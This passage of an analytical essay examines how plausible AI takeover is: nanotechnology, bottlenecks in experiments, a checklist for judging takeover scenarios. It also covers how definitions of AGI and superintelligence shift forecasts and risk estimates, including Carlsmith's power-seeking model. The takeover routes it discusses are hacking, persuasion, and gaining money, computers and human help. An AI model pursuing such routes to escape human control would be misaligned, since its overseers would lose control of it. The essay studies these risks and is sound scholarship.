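Readers found more ordinary explanations for much of this. Rainbolt's famous clips show his best guesses, and he credits practice for his skill. Guzmán's brother ran the cartel while associates brought suitcases of cash to bribe the prison staff. Bank robbers surrounded by police may do best to surrender anyway. A camera can do much of what Wiltshire did, and owning a chess program doesn't make anyone powerful. One reader suggested the Russian revolutionary Sergey Nechayev as a better example than Guzmán. Nechayev won over his prison guards with propaganda and used them to contact a terrorist group outside.

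Another reader argued that an AI with all these skills at once would be in a different position from a person with one of them. The reader wrote that either there is some human skill that AI can never learn, or AI can become extremely powerful. The reply was that this assumes most of the conclusion, because nobody had shown that one system would acquire all the skills. That reply is weaker now than in 2025 for skills that a model can practise on a computer, such as forecasting and persuasion by text, but it still has force for skills that depend on money, contacts or a reputation.

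Scott Alexander tried to get better evidence in *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025). He begins with a chimpanzee in a tree that feels safe from people because it can't imagine a ladder, let alone a helicopter. A superintelligence might have methods equally unimaginable to us. He also gives the opposing argument, that the step from chimpanzee to human may have been a one-time gain. People can imagine starships they can't build, so even a much more intelligent machine might only build things we have already thought of.

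Alexander then gave o3, at the time OpenAI's newest model, five increasingly difficult pictures. It correctly placed a featureless plain on the border of Texas and New Mexico, although its more specific guess was about 110 miles off. It recognised that a photograph of some rocks and the flag of an imaginary country was taken near Gorak Shep in Nepal. It failed on a student's room and a patch of lawn, and when shown a rectangle of brown water, it named the right river only as its fourth guess. It also placed Alexander's old house in Minnesota instead of Michigan. He wrote that the experience slightly calmed his nerves, because o3 seemed to use clues that people can understand, such as rock types and the colour of the sky.

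Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr* reported more mixed results. One reader tested ten photographs and found that o3 did best at tourist sites, but it placed a photograph of central Illinois in Japan. Another suggested that OpenAI had probably trained the model on such puzzles, since their answers are easy to check. In one benchmark, AIs and human professionals did about equally well. Alexander replied that if Rainbolt can tell where a photograph of blue sky was taken, he is as far above ordinary players as a helicopter engineer is above a chimpanzee, and people should expect even greater surprises from a superintelligence. A reader called this an "unreasonable way to spin it".

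These examples are good evidence that people misjudge what is impossible, so "I can't see how it would do that" is a poor reason to feel safe. But they don't show that any particular feat is possible. Expertium chose people who had succeeded, so we can't tell from the examples how many other impossible-looking feats really are impossible. We can believe that a superintelligence would surprise us without knowing what it would do, but we need some further reason to believe that one of the surprises would be enough for a takeover.

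The chimpanzee comparison also leaves out what it takes to build a helicopter. A lone person in the forest, however clever, couldn't do it. Helicopters required mines, oil refineries and thousands of engineers, who spent decades testing machines that often crashed. Another objection, from Nintil, is that air conditioning would have baffled people in the tenth century partly because it relies on physics nobody then knew, whereas people today roughly know the relevant laws. Nintil therefore expects an AI's plan to have alien details but familiar main steps, such as getting money, computers and human help. That is reasonable for the main steps, though chess beginners who know all the rules still can't foresee how a grandmaster will beat them.

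### The dispute over nanotechnology

Molecular nanotechnology has been the main test case for arguments from physical possibility. It would use machines far smaller than a cell to build things molecule by molecule, and some of the proposed machines could also copy themselves. The engineer Eric Drexler developed the idea in a 1991 thesis. In 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky used it to illustrate how a superintelligence with only an internet connection might kill everyone. In his scenario, people would unknowingly make the first components for the AI, which would use them to build better machines and eventually self-replicating ones.

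Yudkowsky called his nanotechnology scenario a lower bound, meaning that a real superintelligence would find something at least as good. In a passage that Nintil quotes, he says he chose nanotechnology because detailed analysis had established "physically attainable lower bounds" on it that were "sufficient to carry the point". Those bounds concern what physics allows, so they support his scenario only if an AI could build such machines, starting from today's laboratories, before anyone stopped it.

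*Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, reviews the progress of the Nanofactory Collaboration. This project of the early 2000s planned to build diamond-like structures by pressing atoms into place with a tiny tool, and hoped to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. As far as titotal could tell, all its publications were theoretical. One simulated placing a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. With the better of two tools, the simulated attempt failed four times out of five, because the atoms tended to come away with the tool. A later paper reported success every time, which titotal found hard to believe.

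Only one experimental team joined the project, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham. The team gave up on diamond after ten months. Apparently only one group had ever imaged the diamond surface involved, so the researchers could not have told whether they had placed an atom on it. They switched to silicon and flipped a tiny mechanical switch. titotal guesses that Drexler's kind of nanotechnology is at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if it ever arrives, and notes that "not proven to be impossible" doesn't mean "inevitable".

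This is good evidence that calculations can miss practical obstacles, since none of the theoretical papers had dealt with how to see the surface. It is weaker evidence about what a superintelligence could do, because one small team working for ten months is a limited test, and a commenter knew of two or three companies still pursuing the technology. titotal also limited most of the analysis to the next decade or so and assumed no intelligence explosion. Another commenter objected that this barely addressed the original worry. titotal answered that the post was about one proposed method, not AI risk as a whole.

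*Contra EY* (2022) argues more generally that an AI can't skip trial and error. Truly new technologies have taken decades to develop. It took 27 years to get from the Wright brothers' first efforts to mass-produced aeroplanes, and 36 years from the first synthetic mRNA to a mass-produced mRNA vaccine. Lockheed designed and built a jet fighter in 143 days, and Moderna made its first batch of COVID-19 vaccine 45 days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, but both teams drew on decades of earlier work. *Contra EY* concludes that an AI would need at least 30 years before it could do without human workers.

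The examples are fair, but the figure of 30 years doesn't follow from them. The decades between invention and mass production included wars, failed companies, and long periods when few people worked on the problem. Some of the time also went to thinking, which an AI would do much faster. To estimate how long an AI would take, we would need to know how much of the 36 years went to experiments that had to be run one after another, and the post doesn't separate out that time.

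*Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process* considers the objection that engineers sometimes build complicated machines that work the first time. An experienced engineer can design a new circuit board on a computer and expect it to work, because the manufacturers have already tested every chip on it and the engineer knows how each one behaves. Nobody has tested parts for nanomachines. If a machine has 100 parts, each with an independent chance *q* of behaving as expected, they all do so with probability *q*¹⁰⁰. This is 99% for *q* = 0.9999, but only 0.6% for *q* = 0.95. A better theory could raise *q* without any tests, but the AI would need some way to know that its theory was better.

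*Grey goo is unlikely* goes through specific designs. For example, a 3D printer that melts its material could not work at microscopic size, because heat spreads too quickly at that scale to keep one spot much hotter than its surroundings. Physics can settle objections of this kind, but they rule out only the designs that the critic has thought of, and an AI might avoid all of them.

The usual defence is that it is hard to rule out anything that physics permits. titotal accepts that much. Some people go further and think that, without strong evidence against it, a sufficiently intelligent system would have a reasonable chance of achieving any given thing that is physically possible. That may be sensible for a mind with unlimited time and equipment, but it is much less sensible for a system with a few months and a budget, because physics permits countless things that nobody can achieve in a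 few months starting from where we are now. Living cells prove that molecular machines can copy themselves, but they are the result of billions of years of trial and error.

Defenders also say that nanotechnology is only an example. *For FAI*, a 2013 post by a LessWrong user, had already asked whether relying on it so much was a good idea. Commenters on titotal's post disagreed about whether the failure of an example should make anyone less worried. One compared Yudkowsky to someone who predicts that a ship's boilers will explode and sink it and, when an engineer shows that the boilers are sound, predicts that the ship will hit a sandbank instead. Another replied that the real prediction was sabotage, and that an exploding boiler was only one way to do it.

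A calculation with invented numbers shows that both are partly right. Suppose someone knows of ten independent routes to takeover, gives each a 20% chance of working, and thinks there is a 50% chance that some unknown route would work. The probability that at least one route works is 1 − 0.8¹⁰ × 0.5, or about 95%. Ruling out one route lowers this only to 93%, but ruling out all ten lowers it to 50%. The probability changes much more if the routes fail for a common reason. Diamond nanotechnology stalled because the experiments were slow and difficult, and the same problem may affect many other inventions an AI would want to make.

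### Thinking instead of experimenting

How much this matters depends on how far thinking and simulation can replace experiments in real time. As in the drug example, a thinker *s* times faster than people shortens only the thinking time, *T*. If the waiting consists of *R* rounds of experiments, each lasting time *E*, the project takes

*T*/*s* + *R* × *E*.

Suppose theory narrows a search for a new material to a million candidates, and a laboratory can test 1,000 per week. Testing them all would take 1,000 weeks, or about 19 years. If a better theory left only 20,000 candidates, testing would take 20 weeks, and a laboratory ten times as large could finish in two. Better thinking and more equipment can therefore reduce *R* greatly. But if the material has to last ten years and there is no reliable way to speed up its ageing, a single round of testing takes ten years.

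*Wouldn't a superintelligence be slowed down*, an answer for newcomers to AI safety, gives several reasons to expect that an AI would spend less time waiting for experiments than people do. It could run many experiments in parallel and get more information from each one. Experiments on very small things can be very fast because the distances are short. People often have enough evidence for a theory well before they test it, as with general relativity, which explained existing observations. And a system that could survey all possible technologies could choose the ones that need the fewest experiments. This last point matters most for takeover, since an AI would not have to invent nanotechnology if another technology that took longer to think of but less time to test would be enough.

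Simulating ordinary matter is hard, even though physicists know the laws that govern its atoms. An exact quantum description of *n* interacting particles with two states each can require 2ⁿ numbers. For 300 particles that is about 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Chemists use approximations instead. The computation required by the most popular one grows roughly as the cube of a molecule's size, so a molecule ten times as large takes about 1,000 times as much. For a much more accurate one, it grows as about the seventh power, so the same increase in size takes about 10 million times as much. titotal notes that high-quality simulations can take days or weeks on a supercomputer. A commenter replied that a patient AI could easily wait weeks or months, but that if it needed years, rival AIs might also attempt takeovers.

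AlphaFold is the best evidence that thinking can replace experiments. Finding one protein's shape in a laboratory can take months or years, and AlphaFold often predicts it in minutes. *Contra EY* objected in 2022 that AlphaFold could not handle groups of proteins or the other molecules that attach to them, but later versions can. However, Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold on well over 100,000 structures that scientists had worked out by experiment over about fifty years. AlphaFold made new experiments unnecessary by learning from old ones, and there are no old experiments to learn from for machines that nobody has built.

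The best evidence on the other side comes from medicine. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine and made the first batch in 45 days, but the United States didn't authorise it for emergency use until 342 days after the virus's sequence was published. If the design and first batch had taken no time, authorisation would have come only about 13% sooner. Most of the remaining time went on testing whether the vaccine was safe and worked in people. An AI could skip authorisation, but it would still need to find out whether its inventions worked.

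The balance differs greatly between fields. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, guesses that perhaps 90% of what holds back pure mathematics is the need for deep thought and routine mathematical work. He thinks AI could plausibly make the field ten times as fast, and AI systems' results in 2026 fit that view. A computer can check a formal proof in seconds, so *E* is close to zero. Much of hacking is similar, because an attacker can test an attack on a copy of the software and usually see at once whether it worked. Duraisamy expects less from AI in drug and materials research, where someone has to make each substance and test it.

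Work from 2026 suggests both that the need to test ideas could limit how much AI speeds up science and that this limit could ease. In Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines*, researchers describe checking AI-generated ideas as the new bottleneck in science. More ideas need not mean more progress. *How AI could slow scientific progress* points out that the number of papers published per year grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015 while progress stayed steady or slowed. But Semafor described a future in which robots with dexterous hands work in laboratories around the clock, making it practical to run experiments that now take too long or cost too much. Latent Space's *The Scientist and the Simulator* reports that OpenAI has already connected ChatGPT to a biology laboratory to improve a method of copying DNA. *Who's working on it?* argues that an AI that can propose experiments, see the results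 and try again will have lost one of its main disadvantages compared with human scientists.

Automation mostly reduces the time between experiments. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes a new furnace at the A-Lab, an automated materials laboratory in California, that will let researchers observe a chemical reaction as it happens instead of seeing only the result. They could then adjust an experiment while it is running and learn more from it. But a recipe that requires three hours of baking still takes three hours when a robot does it.

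The evidence suggests that thinking replaces experiments well where the rules are known and take little computation to apply, or where a lot of relevant data already exists. Elsewhere it can reduce the number of experiments, but nobody knows how many a mind far better than ours would still need. This need for experiments makes a sudden takeover with entirely new physical technology doubtful, though not impossible. It is a much weaker reason to doubt a takeover by hacking, persuasion and the use of existing machines. Nintil assumes that advanced nanotechnology is impossible and that AI can't greatly improve itself or out-manipulate the best human con artist, but still finds plenty of risk in AIs that are fast, have excellent memories and plan well.

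### A checklist for takeover scenarios

The research organisation Epoch AI argues in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) that people have thought hard about how capable AIs might become but rarely about how difficult particular technologies are. It suggests choosing one technology and defining it concretely, stating how many AIs there are, how fast they run and what equipment they control, and then estimating how long they would need. It found only one public example, an analysis by Damon Binder in which an economy with plenty of robot labour could double its solar power in weeks.

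Such estimates can be useful even if nobody can model a superintelligence. If a billion AIs at the level of top human experts could develop a technology within a few years, then a billion smarter AIs with the same equipment could too. This gives a lower bound on what a superintelligence could achieve, which Yudkowsky's scenario lacks. Epoch AI cites some past successes of this kind of reasoning, such as Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 calculation that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, made 41 years before a rocket first reached space. Epoch AI admits that it chose its examples selectively and that the failures might look much worse.

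The same approach works for takeover scenarios if we divide them into steps and ask what each step needs.

| What the step needs | Example | Evidence that an AI could do it | How far faster thinking helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only thought | Finding a flaw in a program the AI can read | AIs have found similar flaws | Very far |
| Matter | Building a chip factory | The AI controls the machines and materials, or can get them | Somewhat, through better designs |
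| Time | Learning whether a new material lasts for years | Past tests on similar materials predict the result | Only by reducing the number of tests |
| People | Getting workers to cooperate and officials not to interfere | Experiments on persuasion, and records of how institutions reacted to past threats | Uncertain, and other AIs may be advising the same people |
| Nothing but the definition | "It would find a way" | None, until someone describes the way | Not applicable |

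Most real steps toward a takeover need several things besides intelligence. In Yudkowsky's scenario, even designing the machines would require data about parts that don't exist yet. Making the components takes materials and other people's laboratories. Each generation of machines has to work before it can build the next, so any failure would cause delays. People also have to remain unaware of the plan until the end. If the only reason to expect the machines to work on the first attempt is that their designer is superintelligent, that step of the argument depends entirely on the definition of superintelligence.

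One can test each step in a takeover scenario by replacing the word "superintelligence" with a description of a system, such as a million copies of the best human engineers working at ten times human speed with access to ordinary commercial laboratories. If a step still seems plausible, there is probably a reason for it that someone can state and check. If it doesn't, whoever proposed the scenario should say what further ability the AI would need and why anyone should expect an AI to have it. Sceptics who say an AI would "run into bottlenecks" should be equally specific about which step would be slow, how slow, and why the AI couldn't choose a different route.

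## How the definition changes a forecast or a risk estimate

Replacing "superintelligence" with a description of the system also helps when someone forecasts its arrival or estimates its risk. The meaning of "AGI by 2030" or "a 10% risk from superintelligence" depends on which kind of system the forecaster had in mind, and people expect some kinds to arrive decades after others.

### Dates for different events

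Metaculus has two long-running questions about AGI. In late October 2026, the median forecast was 3 September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI and 8 November 2030 for the first "general AI system". In July, the medians had been August 2028 and October 2032. The forecasts moved about one to two years earlier in a few months, while the October dates for the two questions are about three years apart.

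Both questions use lists of tests. In an older version of the weaker question, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, a single system has to pass a Turing test of the kind used for the silver Loebner Prize, and score 90% on questions that require common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. It also has to score at the 75th percentile on the SAT mathematics section and learn to explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge in less than 100 hours of play. A typical college-educated person could easily do all of this. The stronger question requires a system to pass for human during two hours of conversation with judges who are trying to expose it, and to assemble a model car, among other tests. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies these criteria, specifies only that at least some people can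 meet them.

The lower quartile of the "weakly general" forecast was 23 September 2026, about a month before the forecast was made. Forecasters thus gave roughly a 25% chance that some developer had already announced a qualifying system. Part of their uncertainty was about whether existing systems met the criteria. One criterion, for example, allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data, which is hard to establish for a model trained on much of the internet.

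The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a much more demanding definition. An AGI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the institute's panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, and the median superforecaster in 2047.

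People who quote the date tend to leave out the condition attached to it. If we treat the medians as one person's forecast, the chance of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. It reaches 50% only when the conditional probability reaches 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. That would be in about 2057, midway between the experts' conditional median of 2050 and their upper quartile of 2065. A footnote in the same post describes the event differently, as a commercial system outperforming "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That is a higher bar than the 90th percentile, so it isn't entirely clear which event the date refers to.

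Wording can change a forecast even when two descriptions sound almost the same. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. For machines that could do every occupation better and more cheaply, the date was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so a 69-year gap is hard to justify. Perhaps "occupation" made respondents think of surgeons and judges, while "task" made them think of tests. A journalist could have reported either date as the researchers' forecast for AGI.

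The GitHub user jdinkla, who collects published predictions, thinks much of the spread between them comes from such differences rather than from disagreement about the evidence. But forecasters also disagree about the same events. Sentinel, a forecasting group, gave a median of 2039 for an AI "much better than the best human at every cognitive task". Apart from the limit on cost, that is a higher bar than the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI, yet its median is 11 years earlier. Some of the difference comes from Sentinel's assumption that no catastrophe or deliberate slowdown would intervene.

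| What the AI must do | Forecasters | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Pass tests that are easy for a college-educated person | Metaculus, October 2026 | 2027 |
| Pass harder tests, including assembling a model car | Metaculus, October 2026 | 2030 |
| Be much better than the best human at every cognitive task | Sentinel, 2026 | 2039, without a slowdown or catastrophe |
| Do every task better and more cheaply than people | AI researchers, 2023 | 2047 |
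| Outperform 90th-percentile professionals in all mainly non-physical occupations | Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | AI researchers, 2023 | 2116 |

Combining forecasts for different events can produce nonsense. Metaculus's forecasters expect the first weakly general AI in September 2027 and the first superintelligent AI 28 months after that. Adding the two puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the same site's forecast for the first general AI system. Medians don't simply add up, though, and only 357 people answered the question about the 28 months, compared with about 1,900 for the general AI system.

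Some people who compile forecasts acknowledge that forecasters define AGI differently. FutureSearch groups several forecasters under the definition "most purely cognitive labor is automatable at better quality, speed, and cost than humans", but says this is "a bit of a stretch" for some of them. The EA Forum post *Situational Awareness*, a two-year scorecard of Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay of the same name, notes that definitions vary but also reports that expert medians fell from roughly 2060 to roughly 2033 in six years. The 2033 date matches the Metaculus forecast in the post's own table, and most Metaculus forecasters aren't AI experts. Some of the fall may therefore come from changes in the question and in who answered it.

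### From a month to ten years

Task length allows a more exact comparison between definitions. METR gives AI agents software tasks and measures or estimates how long skilled people take to do them. It then fits a curve that relates an agent's success rate to the human time, as explained in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. In May 2026, METR put the horizon at 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Horizons had recently been doubling about every four months.

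Imagine that one person reserves the word "superintelligence" for systems with a horizon of a month, and another for systems with a horizon of ten years, the length of the human projects in Google DeepMind's standard. A month is 167 working hours, the figure used in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), and ten years is about 20,000. If the horizon is now *H* and doubles every *d* months, it reaches length *L* after

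*t* = *d* × log₂(*L*/*H*) months.

Going from 16-hour tasks to month-long tasks takes 3.4 doublings, and going from 16 hours to ten years takes 10.3. At four months per doubling, the first person's superintelligence arrives after about 14 months, in mid-2027, and the second's after about 41 months, in late 2029. The second definition requires tasks 120 times as long but adds only a little over two years, because each doubling takes the same time. If doublings took seven months, as they did on average from 2019 to 2025, the two dates would be 24 and 72 months away. The choice between these definitions therefore affects people's dates less when they expect faster progress.

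This arithmetic shows how the definitions compare, but it is a poor forecast. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, so the starting point is uncertain. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that only 31 tasks in the set take people eight hours or more, and that METR had timed people on only five of them. The extrapolation also assumes that every doubling is equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. A model can therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling. This gives some support for extrapolating, but nobody has tested it on tasks that take years.

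The forecast also depends on the success rate the definition requires. At 80% instead of 50%, Mythos Preview's horizon was only 3 hours and 6 minutes. From there, a one-month horizon would take about 23 months to reach and a ten-year horizon about 51. The type of work can matter even more. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If the horizon for some kind of work were 100 times shorter than for software, reaching any given length would take 6.6 more doublings, or 27 months at the same rate, which is about as long as the wait between the one-month and ten-year definitions.

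Task length also leaves out how many people do the work. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could do one each. Google DeepMind's standard involves tens of thousands of experts, and 30,000 experts working for ten years put in about 600 million hours. Much of their work could be divided up like the mathematics problems, but much of it couldn't. So 41 months isn't a good estimate of when an AI could outperform them, and neither is the more than eight years (25 doublings) it would take to reach a single task of 600 million hours.

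The agents also do worse on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October, agents completed 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own and 35% of its four-to-eight-hour ones. The 50% horizon for this work is probably two or three hours, far below 16. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that extrapolations from METR's tests greatly overestimate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is growing. He is probably right that they overestimate it, since METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. But agents are also improving quickly at real work. In March, OpenAI's agents completed only 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks. By October they completed 35% of tasks twice as long, so the length they could manage at a 23% success rate had more than doubled in seven months.

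METR published its newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. A definition of AGI that requires this kind of judgement could give a much later date for its arrival than one based on programming, even if the tasks took people equally long.

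Progress could also speed up. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that METR found benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, mostly because of help from AI. If task horizons also began doubling 1.9 times as fast, the 41 months would shrink to about 22.

### Two factors that have to match

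A risk estimate depends on the definition in two places. For a given period and some kind of system *D*,

P(takeover by *D*) = P(someone builds *D*) × P(takeover | someone builds *D*).

Let the weak definition of *D* cover any AI that matches people at most cognitive work, and the strong definition cover only AIs far beyond humanity as a whole. Every strong system then also meets the weak definition. Assume, purely for illustration, that only strong systems can take over, that the chance of anyone building at least a weak system this century is 80%, and that the chance of anyone building a strong one is 10%. If someone does build a strong system, the chance of takeover is 40%. Strong systems then exist in only one in eight of the futures that have weak ones, so the chance of takeover given a weak system is 40%/8, or 5%. The two definitions lead to the same risk:

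weak: 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04

strong: 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04

But if someone takes the first factor from a survey about weak systems and the second from an essay about strong ones, the result is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. The opposite mixture gives 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. Using 0.8 in place of 0.1 makes the first result eight times too high, and the reverse swap makes the second eight times too low. Neither result looks obviously wrong, and each factor may be a good estimate for the system it describes.

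The two definitions give the same risk only because weaker systems never take over in this example. If futures with only weaker systems also carried a 2% chance of takeover, they would add 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.014, raising the total risk to 0.054. Someone using the strong definition would still get 0.04, missing about a quarter of the risk. A limit definition would miss more, because its first factor would be tiny and, even if the second were 1, the product would leave out every takeover by a system that fell short of the limits of physics. With "takeover-capable AI", the second factor covers only whether such a system tries and succeeds, so the first has to account for the strength of the world's defences.

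### Estimates that mix definitions

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022), for example, adopts Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence, then lists estimates of 18%, 5% and 10% for the probability that an ASI causes an existential catastrophe. The first two come from surveys about "high-level machine intelligence", which the survey behind the 18% defined as a machine able to do most jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. That is a much lower standard than Bostrom's. The 10% is the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate for the whole century, so it already includes the chance that nobody builds such an AI. Multiplying it by the probability of building an ASI would count that uncertainty twice.

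We can roughly convert the 18% into a risk given superintelligence. Respondents to the same survey gave a 75% chance that superintelligence would follow within 30 years of high-level machine intelligence. If only superintelligence could cause the catastrophe, and did so within that time, the risk given superintelligence would be 0.18/0.75, or 24%. McAleese also adds 30 years to the survey's median date for high-level machine intelligence, 2040, to get a 75% chance of ASI by 2070. But the 75% applies only if high-level machine intelligence arrives by 2040, which respondents thought no more than 50% likely. These corrections matter little to McAleese's argument, which compares risks that differ by factors of thousands, but they would matter more to someone choosing between a 10% and a 20% estimate.

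*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) allows a cleaner comparison because the same experts gave estimates for different types of AI. They estimated the chance, by 2100, of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The median estimate was 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 10% if AI by then matches or surpasses the best people at both cognitive and physical tasks.

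That 10% can't be multiplied by the experts' 80% chance of AGI before 2100 to get 8%, because the two numbers are about different systems and dates. The 80% is for a system that need not do any physical work and might arrive in 2090, while the 10% is for much more capable AI by 2030. Readers couldn't tell this from the source of the numbers, since both come from the same panel within a few months.

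The 23% that the institute's experts gave for rapid progress is their prediction of what share of the panel would say that the world in 2030 most resembled the rapid scenario. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* clarifies that it is not a probability. Even if everyone were certain how capable AI would be in 2030, 23% of the panel might call that level of capability rapid progress while the rest disagreed. So 0.23 × 10% doesn't give the risk from rapid progress either.

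A risk estimate also depends on how the outcome is defined. Metaculus's forecasters give a 1% chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI, but an AI takeover could leave most people alive, and it could happen after those five years. The meaning of the 1% also depends on which definition of AGI starts the five years. If it is weakly general AI, superintelligence might not arrive within that period, since the upper quartile for the gap between the two is 117 months.

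Some forecasters disagree even when they use the same definition. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports forecasts from 22 people who disagreed about AI. They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that kept the population or the world economy extremely small for a million years. The concerned group estimated 20% and the sceptical group 0.12%. These estimates differ by a factor of more than 160, so a mismatch in definitions that changed them by about a factor of eight, like the one above, couldn't explain the gap. The definition still affects both estimates, because a takeover that left a billion people alive with a working economy wouldn't count.

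### Models that break the risk into steps

One way to avoid mismatched factors is to write out every step to disaster for a single kind of system. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, do this with a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to show which combinations of failures cause an accident. Their model, ASI-PATH, defines an ASI as an AI "significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects" and covers only ASIs that arise when AIs repeatedly improve themselves. Six conditions must all hold for a catastrophe:

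- Self-improvement can lead to superintelligence.
- People build an AI that can start the process.
- Attempts to contain it fail.
- Attempts to give it safe goals fail.
- It does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

Barrett and Baum don't assign probabilities to the six conditions because they consider many of the probabilities too uncertain. The chance of catastrophe would be the product of all six, each conditional on the earlier conditions being met. If each probability were 80%, the chance of catastrophe would be 26%, and if each were 50%, it would be 1.6%.

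The model has a clear definition and explicitly includes safe goals and deterrence, but two of its conditions each combine questions that need separate answers. The first covers both whether physics allows superintelligence to arise through self-improvement and whether people can start the process. Someone who considered only the physics might enter 0.99. If they also thought there was only a 30% chance that people could start the process, the right number would be about 0.3, and entering 0.99 would make the final estimate more than three times too high.

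The other problem is that in ASI-PATH, an ASI gains a decisive strategic advantage whenever containment fails. Containment broadly includes measures such as enhancing people's abilities and using other AIs as guards, but the model has no separate step in which an uncontained ASI tries to gain power and fails. Its structure therefore partly determines the estimated risk of takeover, whatever numbers people enter. The model also doesn't count loss of control as a catastrophe in itself, so its final probability would exclude a takeover by an AI that then did no great harm.

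Another approach is to replace a broad definition with something narrow enough to analyse mathematically, though this can change the question. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, starts from Bostrom's equation for an intelligence explosion,

d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*,

where *I* is a system's intelligence, *O* is the effort that goes into improving it and *R* is how strongly it resists improvement. If the system adds to the effort in proportion to its intelligence and *R* stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. But if *R* also rises in proportion to intelligence, growth settles down to a constant rate and there is no explosion.

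Benthall complains that Bostrom never defines intelligence in a measurable way, so Benthall considers only the ability to predict. A system can't make its calculations more than perfectly accurate, run faster than its hardware allows or get new data without interacting with the world. Benthall concludes that a system could not cause an intelligence explosion just by rewriting its own software, and that people should worry about other things. The conclusion about software is reasonable for prediction, but it doesn't show that people should worry about other things. AI companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on the hardware that Benthall's system lacks, and a system could become far more powerful just by copying itself a million times, without predicting any better.

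A later model separates the steps better. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers AIs that can plan, understand their own position and outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They don't have to be superintelligent. He gives a 65% chance that building them will be possible and affordable by 2070, and an 80% chance that there will then be strong incentives to do so. He also gives a 40% chance that safe versions will be much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones, a 65% chance that some of the AIs will seek power in harmful ways, a 40% chance that this will permanently disempower humanity and a 95% chance that this will be an existential catastrophe. The product is about 5%. ASI-PATH has no separate step for disempowerment, which critics can dispute here without rejecting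 the rest. Carlsmith's estimates also depend on his definition. For ASI-PATH's system, which is better than people in all respects, the chance that it can be built by 2070 would have to be lower, and the chance of disempowerment would probably be higher.

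## How safety plans, laws and contracts use the definitions

An engineer does not need these probabilities if breaking a safeguard is physically or mathematically impossible, because the safeguard would hold even against an AI at the limits of physics and mathematics. Cryptography provides the clearest example.

### A cipher that no intelligence can break

The one-time pad encrypts a message with a random key as long as the message. The sender numbers the letters of the alphabet from 0 to 25 and adds each letter of the key to the matching letter of the message, starting again from 0 after 25. With the key QEWLXM, the message ATTACK becomes QXPLZW. The receiver has the same key and subtracts it to get ATTACK back.

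An eavesdropper could try all 26⁶ possible keys, about 309 million, and would be no wiser. The key QEWLXM turns QXPLZW into ATTACK, but the key NTKHMT turns it into DEFEND, and every other string of six letters also has a key that produces it. All the keys are equally likely because the sender chose one at random. The mathematician Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that for every message *m* and encrypted text *c*,

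P(*m* | *c*) = P(*m*).

An eavesdropper who, before intercepting the text, thought there was a 70% chance that the message was ATTACK should therefore still think so afterwards. The same is true of a superintelligence, because the text contains no information about the message except its length.

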